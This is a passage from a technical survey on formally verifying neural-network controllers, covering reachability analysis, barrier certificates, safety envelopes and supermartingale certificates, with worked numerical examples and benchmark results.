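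The validated box covers the whole step, but it is a loose description of where $x$ is at the end. Knowing the box makes a better calculation possible. The second derivative is $x$, which the box limits to between 0.8 and 1, so

$$x(0.1) = 0.9\,x(0) + 0.005\,r, \qquad 0.8 \le r \le 1$$

This puts the final state between 0.814 and 0.905, compared with a true range of 0.8144 to 0.9048. The analysis uses the loose box to check for collisions during the step and the tight range to start the next step.

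### Flowpipes made of Taylor models

A *flowpipe* is an over-approximation of the set of states that the system visits during a stretch of continuous time. The box from 0.8 to 1 is a crude flowpipe. A Taylor model whose polynomial includes both time and the start state gives a much tighter one.

The polynomial comes from *Picard iteration*, which puts a guess for the solution into the right-hand side of the differential equation and integrates to get a better guess. For $dx/dt = -x$ and a start state $x_0$, the guesses are

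$$x_0, \qquad x_0(1 - t), \qquad x_0\Big(1 - t + \frac{t^2}{2}\Big)$$

Suppose the software stops there and assumes that the remainder is at most 0.0002 in either direction. To check this bound, it runs one more iteration with the remainder included. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, this adds a new term of at most $t^3/6 \approx 0.00017$, and integration shrinks the old remainder to 0.00002. The total is below 0.0002, so the bound holds. The formula with this remainder therefore encloses every solution at every moment of the step, for every start state between 0.9 and 1.

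A full polynomial requires a lot of computation when there are many variables. With 72 state variables and time, a quadratic polynomial for each state variable needs about 200,000 coefficients in total, while linear ones need about 5,300. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* therefore keeps only linear terms and, optionally, terms that multiply a variable by time. Each Taylor model then has a fixed size, so a graphics processor can handle many of them at once.

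The calculation took 0.14 seconds on a model of one quadcopter with 12 state variables. On a model of six linked quadcopters with 72 state variables, it took 0.20 seconds to cover 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each. For the larger model, the computed ranges of position were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges found by simulating 100,000 random runs. Random runs can miss extreme states, so the computed ranges are on average at most 1.37 times as wide as the true ones.

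The method's bounds are looser for jointed machines and long runs. For an arm with ten joints, the computed range for the tip was 0.84 by 1.23, compared with 0.48 by 0.63 in simulation. Cutting the start set into 512 pieces reduced the computed range only to 0.74 by 0.90. For a quadcopter under neural control, when the analysis covered five times its usual duration, 42 percent of the flowpipes grew without limit. The rest had a median volume 18.6 times that of the simulated runs. Cutting the start set into eight pieces along the three rotation angles reduced the share that grew without limit to 24 percent and the volume ratio to 6.2.

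Zhang and colleagues avoid this accumulation by treating the state at a chosen time as a function of the start state and searching for its minimum and maximum. The search relies on a limit on how fast the function can change, which they estimate by multiplying the steepest slope seen so far by a safety factor. Their tool took between 0.4 and 4 seconds on six benchmarks, while an older Taylor-model tool took between 5 seconds and almost four hours. But the sampling could miss a narrow region with a steeper slope, and then the computed range would be too small. The tool also bounds the state only at the chosen times, so it could miss a collision like the one at the start of this section.

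### Following the limits of a box

Boxes need much less computation than Taylor models if the analysis follows only their limits. A trajectory inside a box can leave only through one of its faces. The lower limit of variable $i$ therefore has to fall only as fast as that variable can fall on the lower face, and the upper limit has to rise only as fast as it can rise on the upper face:

$$\frac{d\underline{x}_i}{dt} = \min_{\text{lower face}} f_i, \qquad \frac{d\overline{x}_i}{dt} = \max_{\text{upper face}} f_i$$

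The *mixed-monotone* method tracks a lower and an upper limit for each of the $n$ state variables, which gives $2n$ equations. A single trajectory of this larger system encloses every trajectory of the original system that starts within the initial limits. In practice, the method replaces the exact minimum and maximum rates of change with a lower bound on the minimum and an upper bound on the maximum. For $dx/dt = -x$ with $x$ starting between 0.9 and 1, each limit follows the original equation, so the enclosure is exact.

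Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, extend this method to systems controlled by a neural network. They compare three ways of using CROWN to bound the network's output. The fastest uses one range of outputs for the whole box. The tightest runs CROWN separately for each face. The compromise runs CROWN once for the whole box and then evaluates the resulting linear bounds on each face. For a vehicle with four state variables, the compromise gave bounds nearly as tight as the separate runs and took about as long as the fastest option.

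Enclosing the state in a box at every instant causes wrapping at every instant. If the state rotates around the origin, with $dx/dt = y$ and $dy/dt = -x$, the width of the box in each direction grows at a rate equal to its width in the other. Each side of a square box therefore grows by a factor of $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$ in one full turn. Putting the rotating square back into a box eight times per turn gave a factor of only 16.

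A proof also has to allow for numerical error in the single trajectory. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the exact trajectory encloses all reachable states, but they compute it with standard numerical methods, including Euler's. For $dx/dt = -x$, ten Euler steps of 0.01 seconds lower the upper limit from 1 to 0.9044, but the true state can be at 0.9048, so the computed box leaves out a reachable state. A validated enclosure of the trajectory would fix this and should need fairly little computation, because there is only one trajectory to enclose.

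### Splitting the boxes that grow

Cutting a box into pieces reduces the error, but most boxes may not need to be cut. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) presents an algorithm that cuts a box only when it is about to become too wide. After each decision, the algorithm follows the box for a fraction of the time to the next decision and uses the change in its width to predict its width at the end of the interval. If the box grows by 5 percent in the first tenth of the interval, it is predicted to end up $1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$ times as wide as it started. If the predicted width exceeds a chosen limit, the algorithm returns to the decision and cuts the box in half along every variable.

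The user can also choose how often to recompute the network bounds, which usually takes most of the computation time. Small pieces can reuse the bounds of the larger box they came from. These bounds remain valid, although new ones would be tighter.

In an experiment with a four-variable vehicle model and one decision every 0.25 seconds, splitting the start set evenly took 4.3 seconds and gave a final box with a volume of 0.80. The adaptive method took 3.3 seconds and gave a volume of 0.79. Reusing network bounds for the smallest pieces cut the time to 1.6 seconds but raised the volume to 1.69. These calculations used Euler steps of 0.01 seconds, so their numerical error must be bounded too.

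### Solving for safety on a grid

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes a number for every state instead of following sets. This number, $V(x, t)$, is the smallest safety margin the system can have at any moment from time $t$ until the end of the run, under the worst disturbances. The margin $l(x)$ might be the distance to the nearest obstacle. If $V(x, t)$ is positive, a system that starts in state $x$ at time $t$ stays safe until the end of the run. Because $V$ is the minimum over every instant, it also covers the time between checks.

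The function satisfies a differential equation:

$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H,\;\; l(x) - V\right\} = 0, \qquad H = \min_{u \in U(x),\, d} \nabla V \cdot f(x, u, d)$$

Here $U(x)$ contains every action the controller might take in state $x$, $d$ is the disturbance, and $H$ is the worst rate at which the state's motion can change $V$. The software starts with $V$ equal to $l$ at the end of the run and works backward in time.

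Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply this to a rover with a neural controller and imperfect knowledge of its position. A network verifier computes the range of actions $U(x)$ for each grid point, allowing for every possible error in the observed state. The region of potentially unsafe states found by NNV 2.0, a tool that follows sets, was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for runs of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for runs of 2.5 seconds, as NNV's wrapping error built up. The grid method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.

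This advantage depends on having few state variables. Lin and colleagues use about 100 grid points for each variable, which gives a million points for the rover's three variables. At that resolution, a model with six variables would need a trillion points, and a quadcopter model with 12 would need $10^{24}$. Solving the equation on a grid also introduces numerical error, which a strict proof would have to bound.

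### Why faster sampling makes verification harder

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, found that a controller was harder to verify when it acted more often, even though acting more often usually improves control. The aircraft they studied taxis at 5 metres per second, and a neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and looked for cells from which the analysis found no way for the aircraft to leave the runway.

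| Decisions per second | Cells with no way off the runway |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

Much of this imprecision comes from dividing the state space into cells. Suppose the closed loop is $dx/dt = -x$ and each cell is 0.1 wide. In one second, states in the cell from 0.9 to 1 move to between 0.331 and 0.368, entirely inside the cell from 0.3 to 0.4. In 0.01 seconds, they move only to between 0.891 and 0.990, which overlaps the cell they started in. The model then allows the state to stay in that cell at every step, so after 100 steps, which is the same one second, the state may still be close to 1 according to the model.

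The result is worse if the bounds on the network are slightly too loose. If the bounds allow the state to rise from 1 to 1.001 in one step, the analysis includes the whole next cell, up to 1.1. After 100 such steps, it may include states up to 11.

Sampling faster increases some errors but not others. An error in the bound on the action causes an error in the state proportional to how long the controller holds the action, so ten times as many decisions produce about the same total error per second. Errors that do not shrink with the interval, such as those from rounding outward to whole cells, occur ten times as often. A method for fast controllers should therefore avoid forming a new box or cell at every decision. It still has to bound the network's output at each decision, so computing time also rises with the sampling rate.

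### A policy that acts at every instant

If the controller is fast enough, it may be easier to treat it as acting continuously. Its network then becomes part of the differential equation. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues present their method as the first for such systems, although the main theorem of Jafarpour and colleagues covered these systems a year earlier.

Standard software for differential equations cannot handle the taxiing network directly, so ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replace it with a separate linear formula in each cell:

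1. They simulate random runs from the cell for one time step and draw a box around the start and end points. They then enlarge the box in case the runs missed something.
2. They fit a linear formula to the network's output in this box. The largest differences between the formula and the network become a noise term.
3. The tool CORA computes which states the plant can reach when the formula plus any allowed noise controls it.
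4. If the computed states leave the box, the formula may not be valid for them, so the method enlarges the box and starts again.

The results form a graph showing which cells can lead to which others. A search backward from the unsafe cells finds every cell that might lead off the runway. The length of a time step no longer depends on how often the controller acts, so analyzing a continuous controller does not require infinitely many tiny steps. The analysis found no way off the runway from 84 percent of the cells. Part of the improvement over the faster sampled controllers may come from the linear formulas, because the analysis of the sampled controllers used only a range for the network's output.

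The 84 percent is not yet proven, because the noise term comes from sampled points. A proof requires a network verifier to show that the network stays within the noise limits everywhere in each cell. Two leading verifiers could not determine this for about 80 percent of the cells, even though one verifier had a time limit of 12 hours. They confirmed most of the remaining cells but found a few where the network exceeded the limits by about 5 percent. Widening the limits by 10 percent lowered the result only to 83 percent, but most cells remained unconfirmed.

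ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues think the verifiers struggled because the limits on the output depend on the input, while these tools mostly check outputs against fixed limits. The guarantee would also apply only to images from a second neural network that stands in for the camera.

Updating the action at every instant makes less sense for a policy that chooses from a short list of actions. Suppose the policy moves $x$ left at speed 1 when $x \ge 0$ and right at speed 1 when $x < 0$. Once $x$ reaches zero, neither action can continue for any length of time, and the differential equation has no solution in the ordinary sense. Sample-and-hold control avoids this because each action lasts until the next decision. A network with continuous outputs normally avoids it too.

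### Impacts and other sudden changes

Some plants do not follow one differential equation all the time. For example, a ball reverses direction when it hits the ground, and a car behaves differently after a gear change. A *hybrid* model describes such a plant with several modes, each with its own differential equation, and specifies when the plant changes mode and what happens to the state at that moment.

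An analysis has to find every time at which a change, such as a bounce, could occur. In the bouncing-ball problem of Bacci and colleagues, a ball starts at rest between 7 and 10 metres above the ground and lands 1.19 to 1.43 seconds later. During those 0.24 seconds, the reachable set contains both falling balls and balls that have already bounced, and the analysis has to follow both. If it puts all the rebounds into one box, it loses the connection between landing time and speed. The box might then include a ball that lands first at the highest speed, although the balls that land first are the slowest.

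Repeated impacts can also stop the analysis from advancing in time. If the ball rebounds at 90 percent of its speed and the controller never hits it, each bounce takes 10 percent less time than the one before. A ball dropped from 10 metres makes infinitely many bounces in about 27 seconds, so an analysis that follows every impact never gets past that time. This can be avoided by modelling the ball as at rest once its speed falls below a small threshold.

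Contact between a robot and an object causes similar problems, because each new point of contact may change the equations. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* lists hybrid systems and systems with frequent contact among its remaining challenges.

### Irregular and late decisions

Real controllers do not make decisions at perfectly regular intervals. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues mention these small variations, called *timing jitter*, as future work. A flowpipe can account for jitter if the start set for the next round includes every state the system can reach between the earliest and latest possible decision times. For example, suppose $dx/dt = u$ and the policy normally sets $u = -1.5x$ once per second. From $x = 1$, the next decision normally happens at $x = -0.5$. If it may come after 0.9 to 1.1 seconds, the start set becomes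 the interval from −0.65 to −0.35.

Checking only the earliest and latest times is not enough, because the worst state may occur between them, like the collision halfway through the second. The model must also specify whether timing errors accumulate. If each one-second interval can vary by 10 percent, the hundredth decision may come after 90 to 110 seconds. If every decision stays within 0.1 seconds of a fixed clock, the hundredth comes after 99.9 to 100.1 seconds.

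Computing an action takes time, and the previous action stays in effect until the new one is ready. To account for this delay, the analysis adds the previous action to the state. After each decision, it tracks the plant under the previous action for the length of the delay, then under the new action. If the delay is longer than the time between decisions, several actions may be waiting to take effect, and each needs its own variables.

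Delay can make a stable loop unstable. Without delay, the policy $u = -1.5x$ halves the size of $x$ at every decision. If each action takes effect one second late, $x$ oscillates, with swings that grow by about 22 percent per decision. A proof that ignores the delay would therefore not apply to the delayed system.

A single error bound can cover sampling, jitter and delay in a continuous-time analysis. A controller that holds its action between decisions is acting on an old reading of the state. The reading's age is at most the longest time between decisions plus the longest delay, and the state can change by at most its maximum speed times that age. An analysis that already allows for measurement errors can treat this change as one more error.

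In the comparison with NNV, the rover of Lin and colleagues moves at 1 metre per second and turns at up to 1 radian per second. Their analysis allows errors of up to 0.5 metres in each position coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading. It therefore also covers a rover with perfect sensors that acts on readings up to 0.1 seconds old, because the rover can move at most 0.1 metres and turn at most 0.1 radians in that time. The result is pessimistic because the analysis allows any error within these limits at any moment, while an old reading is wrong only by the rover's latest movement.

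## Safety without a time limit

A cruise controller has to be safe however long the trip lasts, but a flowpipe covers only a fixed number of seconds. The basic procedure removes the time limit when a new reachable set falls inside the earlier ones. With continuous actions or continuous time, this may never happen, even for a safe system, because the computed sets keep growing. The alternative is to propose a set of states and prove that the system cannot leave it.

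### Why the computed sets keep growing

Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin, as in the earlier example of wrapping, and also moves it 10 percent closer to the origin. Every run spirals inward. But an upright box around the rotated square is $0.9 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.27$ times as wide as the previous box. After ten steps the box is about 11 times as wide as at the start, while the true set has shrunk to about a third of its original width. No box ever fits inside an earlier one, so the stopping test never succeeds.

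The test succeeds only if the closed loop pulls states together faster than the analysis adds error. With a short list of actions, the analysis treats each action separately and adds little error per step. Continuous actions add error because the analysis must bound a range of outputs, and continuous time adds a remainder term at every integration step.

Better shapes, or bounding several steps together, can help here too. But with a neural network in the loop, the shapes are no longer exact, and checking whether one complicated shape lies inside a union of others can itself be hard.

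### Checking a single step

An invariant does not have to come from reachable sets. Any set will do if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains every start state.
2. From every state in the set, every possible next state is also in the set.
3. It contains no unsafe state.

The analysis calculates only one step, so errors cannot build up. They just use some of the margin in the second condition.

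A *barrier function* describes such a set with a formula. It assigns a number $B(x)$ to every state, and the proposed invariant contains the states where $B(x) \le 0$. If $F(x)$ is the next state, the conditions are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every start state,} \\
B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every unsafe state,} \\
B(F(x)) &\le 0 && \text{whenever } B(x) \le 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the shrinking rotation, let the start square extend 1 unit along each axis and let every state with $x \ge 1.5$ be unsafe. Let $B = x^2 + y^2 - 2$. The disc where $B \le 0$ just contains the square, and $B$ is at least 0.25 in the unsafe set. Each step multiplies $x^2 + y^2$ by 0.81, so a state in the disc moves to one where $B$ is at most $1.62 - 2 = -0.38$. The system therefore stays in the disc and is safe forever, although boxes were not enough to prove it. Even if imprecise bounds on a network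 allow the next state to be off by 0.14 in any direction, it still lands in the disc.

### Why continuous time needs a derivative

In continuous time there is no next state, so the third condition needs a different form. The value of $B$ changes continuously along a run, which means that it can go from negative to positive only by passing through zero. At the last moment before it turns positive, it cannot be falling. It is therefore enough to show that $B$ falls wherever it equals zero. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, state this condition as

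$$\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x) < 0 \qquad \text{wherever } B(x) = 0$$

Here $f$ is the rate of change of each state variable in the closed loop, and the gradient $\nabla B$ measures how sensitive $B$ is to each variable. By the chain rule, their dot product is the rate at which $B$ changes along a run. Calculating this rate doesn't require solving the differential equation.

As an example, take a mass on a track with position $x$ and velocity $y$, and a policy that sets the acceleration to $-x - y$ at every instant. Both variables start between −0.5 and 0.5, and positions of 1.1 or more are unsafe. Let

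$$B = x^2 + xy + y^2 - 0.75$$

The largest value of $B$ in the start set is 0. At a position of 1.1 or more, $x^2 + xy + y^2$ is at least $\tfrac{3}{4}x^2 \approx 0.91$, so $B$ is positive. The rate of change is

$$(2x + y)\,y + (x + 2y)(-x - y) = -(x^2 + xy + y^2)$$

which is −0.75 wherever $B = 0$. No run can cross that line, so the mass never reaches the unsafe positions.

A circle fails this test, though it seems a more natural guess. The rate of change of $x^2 + y^2$ is $-2y^2$, which is zero when the mass is momentarily at rest. Simply allowing a rate of zero would be unsound. If $dx/dt = 1$ and $B = x^3$, the rate of change of $B$ is zero at $x = 0$, yet the state crosses the boundary there.

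Li and colleagues give a condition that the circle does satisfy. Their function $h$ has the opposite sign, so the safe side is where $h \ge 0$. They require $\nabla h \cdot f \ge -\alpha h$ everywhere on that side, for some $\alpha > 0$. The margin $h$ may then shrink, but no faster than $e^{-\alpha t}$, so if it starts positive, it stays positive. Papers differ in their choice of sign, so anyone combining conditions from two sources should check which side is safe in each.

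When disturbances are bounded, the condition must hold for the worst disturbance at each state. Unbounded random disturbances require a supermartingale certificate, which limits the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe rather than ruling it out.

These conditions assume that the policy updates its action at every instant. For the earlier example with $dx/dt = u$ and $u = -3x$, the function $B = x^2 - 1$ changes at a rate of −6 at $x = \pm 1$, which proves that $x$ stays between −1 and 1. If the same policy makes only one decision per second, it holds $u = -3$ for a full second after choosing it at $x = 1$, and $x$ reaches −2. A proof for a sample-and-hold controller has to use the action the controller is holding, not the one it would choose now.

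### Learning a barrier function

Suitable formulas are hard to find by hand when the loop contains a neural network. An older technique, sum-of-squares programming, can search for them automatically but generally needs polynomial equations. Researchers therefore often train a second neural network to serve as $B$, usually in a loop:

1. Training adjusts the network until the conditions hold at a sample of states.
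2. A verifier checks the conditions over the whole region.
3. If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, that state joins the training data and the loop starts again.

Even a perfect fit to the samples does not prove safety until the verifier succeeds. If the conditions fail only in a square patch 0.0005 units wide, inside a square region 1 unit wide, there is a 78 percent chance that a million random samples will all miss the patch. An error this small would not matter in most machine learning, but here the patch may be a gap in the barrier, and runs that start far away may reach it and escape.

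Checking the whole region is difficult because the condition multiplies the network's gradient by the plant's equations. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends bound propagation to this check. A network's gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer, and the method encloses each product between linear functions. It does the same for the plant's equations, then combines the results into a linear bound on the whole condition.

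The method then uses branch-and-bound on triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, instead of boxes. A piece passes if it lies entirely outside the proposed invariant or if the bound proves the condition everywhere in it.

On four systems with two or three state variables and no control input, the new method took between 1.7 and 145 seconds. The nonlinear solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two of these systems and timed out on the other two. On cart-pole, which has four state variables, the new method took 2,147 seconds and needed about three million pieces, even though the barrier network had only two hidden layers of 64 units. The number of variables therefore still limits this approach.

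These results concern *control* barrier functions, which show that some permitted action keeps the system safe in each state, not that a trained policy chooses it. To check a policy, the verifier must use the policy's own action in the barrier condition. Li and colleagues' computation graph allows this because it can include the gradient as well as the policy and plant.

The conditions that Vertovec and colleagues check also do not cover the outer border of the region. In their cart-pole problem, only the cart's position can make a state unsafe, and the region ends where the pole leans by 30 degrees. If the proposed invariant touches that border, a run might leave the region there, and the proof would no longer apply. A complete proof needs either an invariant that lies inside the region or a check that no run can cross the border.

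### Putting the verifier into the training

Li and colleagues report that training on counterexamples often needs a specially designed starting network and may produce a network that is hard to verify. They recommend *certified training*, which adjusts the weights to improve the verifier's guaranteed bounds instead of the values at sampled points. For a two-dimensional quadcopter model, a network trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

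Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verification step. They pass the whole start and unsafe sets through the network as zonotopes. The training loss for the unsafe set is zero only if the guaranteed lower bound on $B$ is positive everywhere in it. The loss for the start set uses the upper bound and the opposite sign. For the derivative condition, the program has to find where $B$ could be zero. This region changes with the weights, so in every round the program splits the state space again and discards pieces where $B$ cannot be zero. A total loss of zero proves that the barrier function is valid. Loose enclosures can keep the loss above zero even when the function is valid, so a failed training run is inconclusive.

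A language model can also propose the formula. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) reports average times from 0.54 seconds for systems with two state variables to 3.98 seconds for five. Its method succeeded on 81.6 percent of the two-variable systems. FOSSIL 2.0, which trains neural barrier functions and checks them with a solver, succeeded on 95.2 percent of these, but its average time rose from 1.27 seconds for two variables to 4.07 for three. The source of a proposal does not affect soundness, provided that a sound check follows.

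Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates replace one verification problem with another. The verifier no longer has to follow the system through time, but it has to analyze the certificate, which is another neural network.

### Splitting the check between network and plant

Checking even one step can be too hard for a solver if it must handle the network and the plant together. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* checks them separately using a *bridge*, a statement about what the network does within the proposed invariant. A network verifier proves the bridge, and a general-purpose solver proves that the plant stays in the invariant whenever the bridge holds.

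The bridge has to relate outputs to states. The paper's example is a counter that goes from 0 to 3 and then starts again. When the counter is at 0, 1 or 2, the network outputs −1, which increases it. When the counter is at 3, the network outputs 1, which resets it. If the bridge only restricts the output to −1 or 1, the solver has to allow an output of −1 at 3, and the counter reaches 4. A bridge that specifies the output for each group of states rules this out.

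The algorithm builds the bridge automatically. It starts with the whole invariant as one box, bounds the network's output there and uses the solver to check whether every possible next state stays inside the invariant. If not, it cuts the box in half along every variable and repeats the check for each part.

The experiments used an object that moves in two dimensions, with $x_{\text{next}} = x + 0.1a$ and a similar equation for $y$. The proposed invariant was a rectangle with $x$ between 0.25 and 0.95. If the output $a$ could be anything from −1 to 1 across the whole rectangle, $x$ might reach 1.05. If the rectangle is cut at $x = 0.6$, the same outputs cannot move an object from the left part beyond $x = 0.7$, so only the right part has to be checked against the right-hand edge.

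Without the split, a solver needed 52 seconds for a network with two layers of 32 units and more than an hour for one with two layers of 64. The compositional method took less than six seconds in all 18 cases, with layers of up to 1,024 units. It proved 17 of the proposed invariants and disproved one. Half of the cases included a disturbance that could reduce each movement by up to 50 percent.

These problems have only two state variables, and a person supplied the rectangle. Halving a box along all 12 variables of a quadcopter model would produce 4,096 smaller boxes each time.

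### Proving a safe envelope first

For many machines, engineers already know which actions are safe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reuse this knowledge. *Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for proving statements about programs that interact with differential equations. Their method works as follows:

1. An engineer writes an *envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing between them.
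2. A proof in the logic shows that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe for unlimited time. The proof includes an invariant.
3. Software converts the envelope into a formula that relates states to permitted actions.
4. A network verifier checks that the policy's action satisfies the formula in every state of the invariant.

The last step is an open-loop check, but it gives a closed-loop guarantee because the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant, and the proof in the logic shows that permitted actions keep the plant in the invariant. Retraining the network does not invalidate the proof about the plant.

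For two cars with gap $p$, closing speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$, the invariant requires a positive gap of at least the stopping distance $v^2/2b$. The rear car may always brake fully. It may choose another acceleration $a$ if it will still have enough room after $T$ seconds, the longest time between decisions:

$$p - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 > \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}$$

A further condition prevents a collision when the gap is smallest partway through the interval, so the proof covers every instant. Decisions may also come early.

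Teuber and colleagues used $T = 0.1$ seconds and a very high braking limit of 100 m/s². With a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 25 m/s, a car that does not brake has 2.5 metres left after 0.1 seconds but needs 3.125 metres to avoid a crash, even at full braking. The envelope therefore requires braking at more than about 21.6 m/s². Near this state, the larger of two trained networks chose unsafe actions, and a simulated run through this region ended in a crash.

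Formulas like this contain squares and products, which most network verifiers cannot handle. The team's tool, N³V, uses OVERT to replace these terms with straight-line bounds and passes the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. When that verifier finds a possible violation, a nonlinear solver can check the original formula in a surrounding region where the network is linear, without encoding the whole network. This removes false alarms, so the answer is exact for networks of rectified linear units.

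The car-following analyses took between 47 and 300 seconds. About 3 percent of the larger network's inputs led to unsafe actions. Teuber and colleagues trained this network further, starting some runs in the unsafe regions, and then proved it safe except at gaps below 0.08 metres and low relative speeds. A backup brake could handle those states.

Of four tools that compute reachable sets, only NNV gave a proof when tried on just 0.009 percent of the same state space. That proof covered 0.1 seconds of the system's operation and took 711 seconds to compute. N³V took 124 seconds to prove safety over the whole space for unlimited time, although it also relied on the separate proof of the envelope.

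Approximating an invariant can make a proof worthless. When Teuber and colleagues tried to verify their invariant with NNV, they had to leave out states near its curved edge, where a wrong action was most likely to matter. With one choice of settings, the check then accepted the original network, which was known to crash.

### Aircraft and airships

The study's largest networks, with 270 rectified linear units, came from VerticalCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict", against an envelope from earlier research. They assumed that the other aircraft was flying level.

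| Previous advisory | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h |
| Six advisories to climb or descend at a minimum rate | unsafe | 3.66 to 5.45 h |

In one unsafe case, the network first told the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The longer times include listing every unsafe region, and each network had between 5,259 and 49,428 of them. The two positive results do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories or cases where the other aircraft climbs or descends. A less thorough search of those climbing and descending cases found failures in these two networks as well.

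Tests can be misleading. After 1.4 million training steps, an airship controller flew for 30,000 steps in random wind without crashing. Verification still found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space, because the controller was vulnerable to sequences of gusts that random wind almost never produces.

An envelope may be stricter than necessary, so an action outside it does not always cause a crash. The method also requires an envelope and a proof for it, and there may be neither for a robot handling unfamiliar objects.

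### Choosing between a time limit and an invariant

A bounded-horizon proof is enough for a task that ends by itself, such as a landing, if the proof covers the longest possible run. If the machine may run indefinitely, the proof needs an invariant, and the best starting point for finding one is a known envelope. When no envelope is known, a learned barrier function is realistic mainly for systems with few state variables.

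Computing reachable sets first is often worthwhile. If the sets shrink, the containment test may succeed without further work. If they settle into roughly the same region, a slightly larger set around that region is a good candidate for an invariant.

The two kinds of proof can also be combined when the start states lie outside the best available invariant, for example because the machine starts far from its normal operating range. A flowpipe can show that every run enters the invariant within, say, five seconds without touching the unsafe set. The invariant then guarantees safety from that point on.

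A failed invariant check may mean only that the proposed invariant was wrong, not that the controller is unsafe. In the compositional experiments, only one network failed, because the system it controls can leave the proposed rectangle. That network may still be safe, since the safe area is larger than the rectangle and the states from which the system leaves may not be reachable from the start.

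## Continuous time with random disturbances

Wind pushes on a drone at every instant. If the wind's strength follows a bell curve, a proof can usually only bound the probability of failure, as with a controller that picks its actions at random. When time advances in fixed steps, this bound can come from intervals on the probability of moving from one cell of the state space to another. In continuous time, the main tool is a *supermartingale certificate*, a function of the state whose expected value never rises as the system runs.

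### Drift plus noise

A *stochastic differential equation* describes a state that changes under a steady influence and a random one:

$$dX = f(X)\,dt + g(X)\,dW$$

The *drift* $f$ is the rate at which the state would change under the policy if there were no noise. The function $g$ sets the strength of the noise. $W$ is a *Wiener process*, a continuous random path whose change over any $h$ seconds follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $h$, whatever happened before.

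Over a short time $h$, the state therefore changes by about $f h + g\sqrt{h}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal random number. If $f$ and $g$ are both 1, the drift moves the state by 0.01 in a hundredth of a second, while the noise typically moves it by about 0.1.

This affects how a function $V$ of the state changes. If the state changes by $\Delta$, then $V$ changes by about $V'\Delta + \tfrac12 V''\Delta^2$. Without noise, $\Delta^2$ is negligible over short times. With noise, it averages $g^2 h$, which is proportional to $h$ just like the drift term. Dividing by $h$ gives the expected rate of change of $V$:

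$$\mathcal{G}V = V' f + \tfrac12\, g^2\, V''$$

The operator $\mathcal{G}$ is the *generator* of the system. With several state variables, the first term becomes $\nabla V \cdot f$, as in the barrier condition without noise. The second becomes half the sum of all second derivatives of $V$, including mixed ones, each weighted by the corresponding entry of the matrix $gg^{\top}$.

### Why the earlier certificates do not carry over

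A certificate for a system without noise depends only on the first term. For $dX = -X\,dt + 1.5X\,dW$ and $V = x^2$, the first term is $-2x^2$, so $V$ passes the noise-free test. But the second term is $2.25x^2$, which makes the sum $0.25x^2$, so the expected value of $V$ rises.

Noise can also stabilize a system. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) gives the example $dX = 0.4X\,dt + \sigma X\,dW$. Without noise, the state grows without limit. If $\sigma$ is above about 0.89, almost every run shrinks to zero.

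A certificate for a discrete-time model may also be invalid for the continuous system because the two can evolve differently. Neustroev and colleagues compare $dX = -\tfrac12 X\,dt + dW$ with a model that subtracts half the state at each one-second step. Apart from the noise, the stepwise model multiplies the state by 0.5 every second, while the continuous system multiplies it by $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$.

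Even a stepwise model with the right distribution at every step misses what happens between steps. A Wiener process that starts at 0 has a 16 percent chance of being above 1 after one second, but a 32 percent chance of reaching 1 at some point during that second.

### From an expected value to a probability

Suppose that $V$ is never negative, equals $a$ at the start and is at least $b$ in every unsafe state. Suppose also that $\mathcal{G}V \le 0$ wherever $V$ is below $b$. If we freeze $V$ in each run when it first reaches $b$, its expected value stays at or below $a$.

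Let $p$ be the probability that a run has frozen by time $t$. The frozen runs contribute $pb$ to the expected value, and the others contribute at least zero because $V$ is never negative. Therefore $pb \le a$, and

$$p \le \frac{a}{b}$$

The bound does not depend on $t$, so it covers unlimited time and every instant.

The choice of $V$ determines how useful the bound is. For example, suppose the state follows $dX = -X\,dt + 0.5X\,dW$ and starts at 1, and states from 3 upward are unsafe. The state stays positive, so any power $V = x^n$ with $n > 0$ is a candidate. Applying the generator gives $\mathcal{G}V = \tfrac{n(n-9)}{8}\,x^n$, which is zero or negative when $n \le 9$.

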